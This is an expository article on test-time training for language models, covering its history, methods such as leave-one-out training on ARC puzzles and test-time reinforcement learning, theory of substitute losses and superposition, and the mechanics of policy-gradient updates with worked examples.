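# Test-time training as a route to generalisation in language models, and why rewards alone are a weak signal at inference

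## What test-time training is and why it is proposed

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods that update a model's weights after the test problem has arrived, using data or feedback drawn from that problem. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers usually set them once, during training, after which the model is *frozen*, meaning its weights do not change while people use it. Test-time training adds another, usually short, round of training between the question and the answer. Researchers first proposed it under that name for *out-of-distribution* cases, which are unlike those the model trained on and on which frozen models often fail.

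One example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) makes training exercises from such pairs by leaving one out. If a puzzle has three solved pairs, A, B and C, the model sees A and B in full plus the first grid of C, and has to produce the second grid of C, which the puzzle already supplies. Hiding the second grid of A or B instead gives two more exercises. Reordering the examples, rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours expands the set to as many as 250.

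The model then trains on the exercises. A *loss* measures how little probability the model gave to the right grid, and each *gradient step* adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. To reduce the computation needed, Akyürek and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights while the rest stay fixed. After a few steps, the model receives all three pairs and the new grid, and answers. The added weights are then discarded, and the next puzzle starts from the original model. This procedure raised a small model's score from about 5% to 29% on a sample of 80 puzzles.

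Training on a test problem is not cheating if the training doesn't use the answer key. OPIG's *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a post from an Oxford research group, explains that test-time training needs no labels for the test points. In the ARC case, the solved pairs used for training are part of the question.

### How it differs from other ways of adapting a model

Akyürek and colleagues describe the general procedure in three steps. It starts from the trained weights θ₀. For a test input d, it builds a temporary dataset and adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss on that dataset, which gives new weights θ_d. The model then predicts with θ_d. In *Test-Time Training Agents to Solve Challenging Problems*, Hübotter (2025) writes that ordinary training produces one function f and answers every input x with f(x), whereas test-time training produces a function f_x for each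 x and answers with f_x(x).

*In-context learning* puts the same three solved pairs in the prompt, and the model picks up the task from reading them, with no change to its weights. It can be combined with test-time training, as in the ARC experiment, where the pairs stay in the prompt after training. In long reasoning, a model writes out many intermediate steps before answering, again with fixed weights. *Best-of-N* samples N attempts from a frozen model and keeps the best one, which requires some way to rank them.

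In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that change the model's state from methods that only use more computation, which they call test-time scaling. They count prompts and external memory as state, along with weights, and concede that the boundary is loose. The distinction still matters for interpreting results because test-time training also uses extra computation, so a gain over a single answer from a frozen model is weak evidence that the training itself helped. Where the training consists of repeated attempts, best-of-N with the same number of attempts is the fairer baseline.

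Ordinary fine-tuning and test-time training both take gradient steps on a loss, but they differ in who or what chooses the data. A developer who fine-tunes a model picks the data before the test case is available, and the one resulting model serves every later question. The ARC experiment used both methods. The researchers first fine-tuned their model on synthetic puzzles of the same general kind, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each test puzzle. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, accordingly place test-time training between offline training and the refinement of answers with frozen weights.

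In work on long texts, "test-time training" often has a second meaning. It refers to models with *fast weights*, a subset of weights that the model rewrites as it reads and uses as memory. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses part of an existing language model's own weights as fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) builds on the fact that each word of a prompt provides a training target, the word that follows it, without extra labelling. It reports gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points on a long-context benchmark across four models. These techniques overlap with the ARC routine but serve a different purpose. Fast weights help a model retain what it has read, which need not help it solve an unfamiliar problem.

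### From local regression to neural networks

Statisticians were fitting models to individual queries decades before anyone fine-tuned a language model. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) sets out their reasoning. If a model is too simple for the function it must approximate, one can either use a larger model or fit the simple one only to the data near the query.

A parabola illustrates the second remedy. If the data are the seven points of y = x² at the integers from −3 to 3, and the model must be a straight line, the best least-squares fit is a flat line that predicts 4 everywhere, the average of the seven values. The second remedy instead refits the line for each test point, using only the two nearest data points.

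| Test point x | True value | One line for all the data | Line through the two nearest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 6.5 |

The refitted line is off by 0.25 each time, and the single line by between 1.75 and 3.75. Doubling the density of the data would cut the local error to about 0.06 but leave the single line as flat as before. Both approaches have at most two adjustable numbers at any moment, but the local one resets them for every question, which requires a new fit each time.

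Locally weighted regression is a smoother version of the same thing. It keeps all the data but multiplies each point's squared error by a weight that falls with distance d from the query, for instance e^(−d²). It then finds the line with the smallest weighted total. Atkeson and colleagues trace the method through papers from the late 1960s and 1970s, including Stone's 1977 paper and Cleveland's 1979 paper, the second of which made the fit resistant to outliers.

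Bottou and Vapnik (1992), in *Local Learning Algorithms*, brought the approach to neural networks. They first trained a network on images of handwritten digits. For each test image, they then found the training images closest to it, pixel by pixel, and retrained the network's last layer on those alone, because retraining the whole network for every image would have taken too long. Bottou reports in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the method had a 3.3% error rate on a standard set of digits, better than any earlier system, but was "quite slow". A rival system reached 2.5% three months later. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, quote the field's motto, Vapnik's advice to seek "the answer that you really need but not a more general one".

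Language modelling arrived at a version of its own, *dynamic evaluation*, which Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2010. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, developed it into a practical method. The model predicts a short segment of text, five words in their word-level experiments. Once the segment is out in the open, the model takes a gradient step on it and moves to the next. Because each prediction comes before the corresponding update, the model never trains on words it has yet to predict. The update rule is

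θ ← θ − η∇L(s) + λ(θ_trained − θ),

where L(s) is the loss on the segment just read and η sets the size of the step. The last term pulls the weights back towards their trained values, so that the influence of older segments fades. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, this lowered the perplexity of their best model from 66.1 to 44.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the model remains undecided.) The gain on newspaper text was smaller, from 57.7 to 51.1, and Krause and colleagues attribute the strong Wikipedia result to patterns that recur from one article to the next. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extends the procedure to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

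Text provides its own training targets, but an unlabelled photograph has no obvious ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by using a *self-supervised loss*, a training objective whose targets come from the input itself. The program rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to recognise the angle. The network has a shared trunk and two branches, one that names the object and one that names the rotation, and it trains on both tasks beforehand. When a test image arrives, ten gradient steps on the rotation task adjust the trunk. The object branch then classifies the image using the adjusted trunk.

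One of their tests used photographs collected to match the original benchmark as closely as possible. People find the two sets equally easy, but the error rate of existing classifiers roughly doubles on the new one. Test-time training reduced the error rate to 15.9%, from 16.7% for the same jointly trained network left frozen. Sun and colleagues called this improvement small relative to the drop in accuracy. On video frames, the method did not improve results for aeroplanes. Most of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, which made the side task trivial, and an aeroplane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up, which makes the task impossible. In both cases the model has nothing useful to learn from the side task.

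### Two arguments for training on the test case

Proponents defend the method on two grounds, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first concerns capacity. A model of fixed size has to compromise among all the inputs it might receive, as the flat line does among the points of the parabola, but the compromise is unnecessary once the actual input is known. Sun and colleagues argued in 2019 that weights that depend on the input escape the limits of a fixed capacity. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to today's large models. These still improve when developers make them bigger, which suggests that even they are too small to represent everything in their training data well. A few steps of training near the test case let the model temporarily "forget" what is irrelevant and use the freed capacity for what matters, an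 idea the paper makes precise with a model of overlapping concepts. If this explanation is right, test-time training can help even with familiar inputs, and with no data beyond what the model has already seen. The benefit should also shrink as models grow, as it did in the paper's experiments on images and text.

Some of the evidence for the capacity argument is weaker than it looks. Hardt and Sun found that training on retrieved text brought a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights much closer to GPT-Neo, a model more than ten times larger, and they suggest that the procedure raises a model's "effective capacity". But GPT-Neo had trained on the whole text collection used in the experiment, and GPT-2 on only part of it. The largest improvement, a fall of more than 60% in the loss measure, came on computer code, which was missing from GPT-2's training data, so much of that gain may simply come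 from new information. The smaller gains on kinds of text that the models had already trained on are better evidence for capacity.

The second argument is that a novel question may require data that did not exist before the question came up. At x = 6, far outside the data, the parabola's true value is 36. The two nearest points are still x = 2 and x = 3, and the line through them gives 24. Refitting the same data more cleverly will not help much, because they contain nothing from that region. But if the learner can measure the curve at x = 5 and x = 7, the line through those two points gives 37.

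In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) make this case for open scientific problems. Solving such a problem requires ideas that are outside the model's training data and, by definition, not yet known to anyone. Earlier systems such as AlphaEvolve have a frozen model make many attempts and put the better ones into later prompts, so only the prompts improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also train the model on its attempts. They reason that the problem was hard because it was out-of-distribution, and that the attempts supply training data specific to it.

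A model's attempts come from the model itself, so they can teach it something it lacked only if something outside the model evaluates them, such as a program that runs the code and times it, or a proof system that accepts or rejects a proof. In the parabola example, the new information came from the measurements, and choosing where to measure would have achieved nothing by itself. Chen and colleagues observe that across the literature on self-improving systems, the demonstrated improvement is stronger when the evaluator is more reliable, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. In the ARC routine, the outside information comes directly from the solved pairs, which the puzzle's designer supplied.

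The two arguments lead to different predictions. If test-time training helps because models have limited capacity, gains should appear on ordinary test cases and shrink as models get larger, and retrieving the right old data should be enough. If it helps because some test problems are novel, gains should be concentrated on those problems, and using a bigger model should not replace feedback about the problem at hand. Both arguments may be correct, but for different methods.

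### Where the training signal comes from

Some methods retrieve their training material. Hardt and Sun built an index of 210 million text sequences. For each test passage, their system fetches the most similar sequences and takes one gradient step on each, from nearest to farthest. Training on 20 sequences gives most of the benefit. Reversing the order worked significantly worse, which surprised them. Plain retrieval can be redundant because the nearest sequences may all contain the same thing. Hübotter describes a selection rule, SIFT, that picks each new example by how much it reduces uncertainty about the test case, given the examples already chosen.

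Other methods use only the test input and any examples that come with it. The rotated photographs, dynamic evaluation and the leave-one-out puzzles all work this way. For prompts without solved examples, researchers have tried making the model's predictions more confident (lowering their *entropy*) or lowering its perplexity on the prompt itself. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and reports that training for confidence can cause a model to drift or collapse, and that recent studies of language models favour perplexity. Both objectives provide information about the question but not about whether an answer is correct.

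A *checker* is a program or proof system that scores an answer without relying on the model's opinion. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model trains on these scores as rewards for its own attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use this method with rewards such as the inverse of a program's running time. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) also places in this category AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proofs that runs additional reinforcement learning at test time.

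For the many questions that have no checker, the model can sample several answers and treat the most frequent one as correct, which gives a *majority-vote reward*. *TTRL* (2025) uses this method. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still described the reliability of such labels as poorly understood.

These sources can be combined. In one experiment Hübotter presents, the system trains by reinforcement learning on retrieved practice problems that are similar to the test problems.

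### How long an update lasts and what it is for

Methods that use the same signal can still differ in what each training run is for. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) defines test-time training as making small, temporary updates. This definition fits the ARC routine well but fits some of the other methods rather poorly.

| Work | What one run of training serves | What happens to the update |
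|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | One puzzle | Discarded |
| Hardt and Sun | One test passage | Discarded |
| Sun and colleagues, standard version | One image | Discarded |
| Sun and colleagues, online version | A stream of images | Kept for the next image |
| Krause and colleagues | One running text | Kept, fading back towards the trained weights |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | One problem | Kept through the run; the best solution is the product |
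| *TTRL* | A set of unlabelled test questions | Kept across the set |

Keeping the update makes sense when the next case resembles the last. Sun and colleagues tested their models on corrupted images, with thousands in a row having the same kind of noise or blur. The online version did better than the version that reset after each image, and its accuracy was still rising after tens of thousands of images. Hardt and Sun reset their model because they saw no reason to expect consecutive passages to resemble each other in this way.

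Training on a whole test set stretches the definition of test-time training, because the model is updated for a group of questions rather than for one. Part of any improvement may then come from the model getting used to the benchmark's format or subject. That can be useful, but it does not show that the method would work on a single new problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues go to the opposite extreme and train for a single problem. Their model may be poor on average and useless for anything else afterwards, provided that one attempt during the run beats the best known solution.

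### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits problems that nobody has solved because it needs only a score for whatever the model produces, whereas fine-tuning on examples needs a correct output to imitate. The *policy* is the model treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, including any reasoning, and the *reward* is its score. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to change the weights to maximise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might produce.

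Say the problem is 17 × 24, and four rollouts end in 408, 398, 418 and 398. A checker gives the correct answer, 408, a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average, the first rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. A gradient update then makes the steps in the first rollout more probable and those in the others less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

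Methods that take their baseline from a batch of rollouts on the same problem are called *group-relative*. The best-known is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which in its standard form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The division puts easy and hard problems on a similar scale. Older methods use a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing, and using the group's average as the baseline removes the need for it. Real groups are larger than four. Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled 512 rollouts per step, in eight groups of 64, over 50 steps, so they compared their method with best-of-N at the same total, N = 25,600.

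If a majority vote replaces the checker for the same four rollouts, the reward goes to the two that gave 398, the most frequent answer. That answer is wrong, so the gradient step makes the mistake more likely.

The simplest way to apply this at test time is to run a standard algorithm such as GRPO on the one test problem, maximising the average reward and starting every attempt from scratch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this naive reinforcement learning and use it as their baseline. Its most basic difficulty is that if all four rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. This is normal on a problem well beyond the model's ability, and Hübotter warns that an agent that keeps retrying such a task may never receive a reward.

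## Theory of fitting a model to a single test case

A test-time training method without a checker cannot compute the loss that matters, because that would require the right answer, so it lowers a substitute loss instead. For example, the image method of Sun and colleagues trains a model to predict how an image has been rotated in order to improve its object recognition. Nearest-neighbour methods train on other images or texts for which they already have the answers. A theory of test-time training has to explain why lowering the substitute loss should also lower the real one.

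### When a step on a substitute loss helps

Call the model's weights θ, the loss on the real task l_m (m for "main") and the substitute loss l_s. The gradient of a loss, written ∇l, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. One step of test-time training replaces θ with θ − η∇l_s, where η is the step size. For a small step, the real loss becomes approximately

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩.

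The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. If this product is positive, the gradients point less than 90 degrees apart and the step lowers the real loss, but if it is negative, the step makes the model worse at the real task.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a shared weight a, then by 2 for the main task or by 1 for the side task. With a = 1 and an input of 1, it predicts 2 and 1. If the right answers are 3 and 2, both predictions are too low. A gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error of the side task raises a to 1.1, and the main prediction improves to 2.2. If the right answer to the side task is 0 instead, the step lowers a to 0.9 and the main prediction worsens to 1.8. In the first case, a step of size 0.5 would bring the main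 prediction to exactly 3, but we can't choose that step size without knowing that the answer is 3.

The approximation ignores curvature, which can cancel the benefit if the step is too long. Sun and colleagues therefore prove a theorem for convex losses, assuming that the gradient of l_m changes no faster than a rate β and that neither gradient is longer than G. If the inner product exceeds a positive number ε, a step of size ε/(βG²) always lowers the real loss. The first-order gain is then more than ε²/(βG²), and curvature can cancel at most half of this bound.

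Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. To see whether the condition still matters, the researchers compared 75 sets of corrupted images, covering 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. For each set they calculated the average inner product and the improvement from test-time training. The two had a correlation of 0.93 for the version that resets after each image and 0.89 for the online version.

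That is strong evidence that alignment matters, but measuring alignment requires the true labels, since ∇l_m depends on them. At test time the label is unknown, so nobody can check the condition for the image at hand. The theorem assumes alignment without showing that it is likely. It also covers only one gradient step. The gradients change as the weights move, so a side task that helps at first may stop helping later.

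### Many concepts in few dimensions

Hübotter and colleagues point out that most earlier theory assumes this alignment, and propose an idealised model that gives a reason for it. The model applies to familiar data and to training on a test case's nearest neighbours in the training set.

It starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*. A concept here is any meaningful property of an input, such as "has fur" or "was taken outdoors". Under the hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal features. The model describes an input x in two ways:

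- Φ(x) is a list with one entry for each of d1 possible concepts. At most s of the entries are non-zero, because any one input involves only a few concepts.
- Ψ(x) is the list of d2 features that the network actually computes, where d2 is much smaller than d1.

The right answer is f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), w⋆⟩, where w⋆ gives each concept's weight in the task. The network cannot access Φ(x) and must answer from Ψ(x).

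With more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. As long as few concepts occur together, overlap does little harm to storage, and the number of concepts that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the last layer has to use one set of d2 weights to turn features into answers for every input, so changing those weights to suit one concept also shifts the answers for all the concepts that overlap with it.

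The smallest case has two concepts and one feature. Half of the inputs contain only the first concept, the other half contain only the second, and the right answer is always 1. The feature is randomly +1 or −1 for each concept. If both concepts get the same sign, a single weight can give the right answer on every input. If they get opposite signs, any weight v gives the answer v for one half and −v for the other. The best choice is then v = 0, with a squared error of 1 on every input. The two cases are equally likely, so the best single weight has an average error of 0.5. A local fit is always right because it chooses its weight after seeing which half the input belongs to.

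Hübotter and colleagues construct the same example at any size. The inputs fall into d1 equally likely neighbourhoods with one concept each, the right answer is 1 throughout, and each concept gets a random direction in d2 dimensions. On average, the best single linear model then has a squared error of

1 − d2/d1.

The right answers for all the neighbourhoods form a vector with d1 entries. A model with d2 adjustable weights can produce only the vectors in a d2-dimensional subspace, and a random subspace of that size captures, on average, a share d2/d1 of the vector's squared length. The rest is error that more data cannot remove. With d1 = 4096 concepts and d2 = 512 features, the error is 1 − 512/4096 = 0.875, whereas a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. Doubling the features to 1024 reduces the error to 0.75. It reaches 0 only when d2 equals d1, while the local fit has no error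 at any of these sizes.

The formula does not depend on the answers being equal. If half of the neighbourhoods have the answer −1 instead of 1, the average error is the same, and a model can no longer succeed by using a constant term to answer 1 every time. The example does assume that the directions are random. A trained network may arrange its concepts better, so 0.875 is not an estimate of any real model's error.

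The training answers in the example contain no noise. For the noisy case, Hübotter and colleagues bound the squared error of a local fit at the test input by a quantity of the order of

σ² s log(d1/s) / k.

Here σ² measures the noise in the training answers, s is the number of concepts active in one input, d1 is the total number of concepts, and k is the number of neighbours used for training. "Of the order of" means up to an unspecified constant factor. With s = 16 and d1 = 4096, s log(d1/s) is about 89. Doubling the total number of concepts raises it to about 100, while doubling the number active in each input raises it to about 155. Doubling k halves the bound. The learner therefore needs examples roughly in proportion to the number of concepts active near the test case, and the total number of concepts has little effect. The number of features, d2, does not appear in the formula, although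 the proof requires it to be at least of the order of s log d1.

The proof covers an idealised learner that considers only solutions using few concepts, but ordinary gradient descent has no such restriction. The full bound also has terms for two kinds of misfit. The neighbours may not follow one simple rule, or the features may lack something the rule needs. Widening the neighbourhood worsens the first kind, so increasing k eventually does more harm than good.

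### Tests on images and text

Nobody can observe a network's concepts directly, so Hübotter and colleagues estimated them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network rewrites a list of features as a longer list, mostly zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The image model CLIP produced 512 features for each photograph, and the autoencoder turned these into 4,096 estimated concepts, with 16 active at a time. For each test image, they then trained a linear classifier on the 50 most similar training images.

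About 180 concepts were active somewhere among the 50 neighbours. Training with a penalty for each concept used kept about 40 of them, and the resulting classifiers were right on 72.64% of test images. Local classifiers that used the reconstructed features reached 72.56%, and a single global classifier on the same features reached 71.26%. A small set of concepts is evidently enough, but it has to be the right set, because using only the concepts active in the test image gave 71.51%. The learned selection left out about five of the test image's 16 concepts, probably because they were misleading.

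The researchers also argue that ordinary local training finds a solution with few concepts even when nothing forces it to. Their evidence is that the two kinds of local classifier gave the same answer for about 89% of images. This is weaker evidence than the selection experiment, because disagreement on about 11% of images is large compared with a gain of 1.3 points. The two kinds' gains may therefore come from different images.

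The main accuracy results use CLIP's original features for ImageNet and a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Only the last layer changes at test time.

| Classifier and where it was scored | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One global classifier, on the test set | 98.57% | 78.33% |
| Local classifiers, each on its own test image | 99.01% | 79.39% |
| Local classifiers, each on its own neighbours | 100.00% | 95.19% |
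| Ten of the local classifiers, each on the whole test set | 36.38% | 77.04% |

Local training removed nearly a third of the errors on MNIST and about a twentieth of those on ImageNet. The last row shows that a classifier adapted to one image is worse than the global classifier on other images, by 1.3 points on ImageNet and 62 on MNIST. The paper does not explain why the drop is so much larger on MNIST. One plausible reason is that the neighbours of a clearly written 7 are almost all 7s, and training on them does nothing to preserve the classifier's ability to tell the other digits apart. On ImageNet, each classifier trained on 600 neighbours, which probably covered more classes.

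In a further ImageNet test, local training produced more correct answers but also raised the average loss on the test images. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the increase to mislabelled test images, and show that local training lowers the loss once they exclude the images that both classifiers got wrong. But this also excludes any case in which local training merely made a wrong answer more confident, so the comparison cannot show whether mislabelling or overconfidence explains the higher loss.

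Three experiments support the capacity argument's prediction that gains shrink as models grow. The digit networks ranged from 280 to about 41,000 weights, and the ImageNet classifiers had hidden layers of 250 to 4,000 units. The language experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on the Pile, a varied text collection. It followed Hardt and Sun's retrieval procedure, with 50 neighbours for each test passage, and used LoRA to train about 1% of the weights. The score was the number of bits needed to encode each byte of the test text given the model's predictions, so lower is better. Test-time training improved the score, but by less for the larger models. The researchers' graphics card could only train models of up to 7 billion weights, so the 32-billion model appears to have served only as a frozen reference. Any claim that the trend continues in much larger models is an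 extrapolation.

Classifying ImageNet images by a vote among their neighbours' labels worked badly, so the gains from local training come from more than copying the labels of similar images. The advantage of local training also grew slightly with the amount of training data, as one would expect if more data provides closer and more informative neighbours.

None of this is specific evidence for sparse concepts. Gains should shrink with model size whenever a model is too simple for the whole problem but adequate for a small part of it. The straight line fitted to a parabola shows the same behaviour without involving any concepts. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Hübotter and colleagues nevertheless present their results as strong additional evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Only the autoencoder experiments bear directly on that claim, and those on ImageNet used reconstructed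 features, with which the classifiers were noticeably less accurate.

A capacity problem also has other remedies. One of the MNIST experiments divided the training images into clusters, trained a separate expert classifier for each, and sent every test image to the expert for its nearest cluster. As the number of experts grew, accuracy approached that of test-time training, without any training at test time. On familiar data, test-time training therefore has to compete on efficiency with larger models and with experts trained in advance.

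### Training on the examples in a prompt

The ARC method trains on solved examples that come with the question, rather than retrieving old data. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of this method, in which the effect of a single gradient step can be calculated.

Each task in their model is a hidden list β of d coefficients. An input x is a list of d numbers, and the right answer is ⟨x, β⟩, possibly with some noise. The prompt contains n solved examples and a new input. The model is one layer of linear attention, a stripped-down part of a transformer, and it predicts

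ŷ = xᵀ W Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs and y their answers. The product Xᵀy is a rough estimate of β, scaled up by n, and the matrix W converts it into a usable one. Pretraining on many random tasks sets W. The frozen model then learns in context, because different examples in the prompt lead to different predictions with the same W. Test-time training takes k further solved examples of the new task and adjusts W by one gradient step, so that the model predicts those answers better from the n examples in the prompt.

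Suppose the pretraining tasks cover all directions evenly, the answers have no noise and β has length 1. The frozen model's average squared error is then about d/(n + d), and one step of the best size reduces it by about

k/(k + d) · d³/(n + d)³.

With n = k = d, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. More training examples reduce it further, but by at most 0.125 in total in this case. The reduction is much smaller with a longer prompt. With n = 3d and k = d, the error starts at 0.25 and falls by less than 0.01.

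When pretraining favours some kinds of task over others, the frozen model's error has two parts. One part, A, is systematic and comes from a W that does not suit the new task. The other, B, comes from the chance variation in which examples the prompt contains. The reduction is about

k/(k + d) · A²/(A + B),

so for a given B, a worse match between pretraining and task means a larger gain. This result supports the use of test-time training on unfamiliar tasks, provided that they come with solved examples.

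Pretraining can also make the result worse. Gozeten and colleagues compare the pretrained W with a W of all zeros, each followed by one gradient step. With evenly spread tasks and n = d/2, the pretrained start is better only when k is below 0.9d. If the new task lies entirely in directions that pretraining never covered, starting from zero is always better. A single step can change W only by a matrix of rank one, which is too restricted to correct a W that fits the task badly. The researchers observed a similar crossover in a network with the GPT-2 architecture that they trained on the same kind of regression task. Pretraining helped when there were few examples to train on at test time, but a random start did better when there were many.

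The formulas describe the effect of one gradient step on a deliberately weak learner, so they are not a general case against pretraining. They also don't show how much a stronger learner could extract from the same examples. With n = k = d/2 and no noise, the examples give d equations in d unknowns, and solving them recovers β exactly. The test-time-trained model, given the same examples, still has an error of about 0.57. In the simulations, extra steps helped, but much less than the first. The exact results are also limited to linear tasks; *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions (2025)* addresses the nonlinear case.

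Gozeten and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a practical transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. After test-time training, it did almost as well with 200 rows in the prompt as the frozen version did with 1,000. They describe this as a fivefold reduction in the number of samples required. But the training step used 1,000 labelled rows, so the method shortens the prompt and reduces the computation for each prediction without reducing the number of labels needed.

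### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The sparse-concept model explains how training on old data can improve answers to familiar questions, but it does not by itself support claims about novel problems. The local fit needs neighbours that share the test case's concepts, and a novel problem may have none. The existing features must also be able to express the local rule. If they cannot, some error remains however many neighbours the learner uses. In the image experiments, training changed only the last layer, so the network could reweight its existing features but not form new ones.

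The prediction about model size supports the same conclusion. People who attempt open research problems will usually choose the strongest model they can get, and under this account freed capacity should matter least in such models. If test-time training still produces a large gain, the gain more likely comes from new information about the problem.

The linear model of Gozeten and colleagues covers tasks unlike those in pretraining, and the gain increases with the mismatch. But the information comes from k correct answers that someone has to supply. An ARC puzzle comes with a few, but for an open problem k = 0, and the formula gives a gain of zero.

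## Theory of learning from a reward on a single problem

An open problem has no correct answers to train on, so the model can learn only from the scores of its own attempts. The derivation of reinforcement learning's update rule shows what those scores must provide for the model to learn.

### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces the attempt y, and R(y) the reward for that attempt. The aim is to raise the average reward, J. Three lines give its gradient with respect to the weights:

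J = Σ π(y) R(y)

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The sums run over all possible attempts. The second line holds because the rewards do not depend on the weights, and the third because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). The last line is an average over what the model produces, so we can estimate it from a sample of attempts when there are too many to list. For each sampled attempt, the algorithm computes ∇log π(y), the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable, and multiplies it by the reward. It uses only the reward's value, not a formula for how the reward depends on the answer, so the checker can be any program.

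Because the probabilities always add up to 1, ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's attempts. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. With G attempts and their mean reward R̄ as the baseline, the estimate becomes

(1/G) Σ (R_i − R̄) ∇log π(y_i).

(The group's mean includes each attempt's own reward, so it isn't strictly a constant, but this only shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/G.)

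This estimate requires attempts whose rewards differ, so the model learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They observe that the problems just beyond a model's ability, which it could learn the most from, are also the most likely to produce such groups.

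### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples attempts in groups of 64. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%, and the other 94% of groups leave the model unchanged. In a group with one success, the mean reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure has one of about −0.13. The model therefore goes through long stretches without any change, interrupted by large updates that each depend on a single successful attempt.

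Larger batches help in proportion to the compute they use. If about one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the 512 attempts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled per step would include at least one success about 40% of the time.

When naive test-time reinforcement learning trains on a single problem with a pass/fail reward, the weights don't change until the first success. Every attempt up to that point comes from the original model, as in best-of-N sampling. The algorithm can learn from the first success, but by then the problem is solved. Under these conditions, it cannot beat best-of-N at finding a first solution.

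A graded reward can distinguish between attempts even when none of them beats the record. If the record for a program's running time is 50 milliseconds and two attempts take 90 and 80, the second gets a higher reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar programs. Whether this also brings the model closer to 50 depends on the problem. Many of the open problems on which researchers have tried test-time reinforcement learning have a graded score.

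### One number for thousands of tokens

A language model writes an attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The advantage multiplies this whole sum, so it weights every token equally. If an attempt contains 9,000 tokens of correct reasoning and then one slip, the update lowers the probability of all 9,000 along with that of the slip. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives examples of trivial slips, such as a bad tool call or an answer that lacks the required formatting.

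*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward. The policy gradient solves it only by averaging. For example, suppose ten attempts each involve one decision that matters and one that doesn't, such as the choice between two equally good notations, A and B. Five attempts use each notation. Only one attempt gets the important decision right and succeeds, and it happens to use A. The mean reward is 0.1, so the success has an advantage of +0.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.1. The right decision receives a total of +0.9. Notation A receives 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.5, although it contributed nothing. The next success is as likely to use B, so the accidental credit cancels out over many successes.

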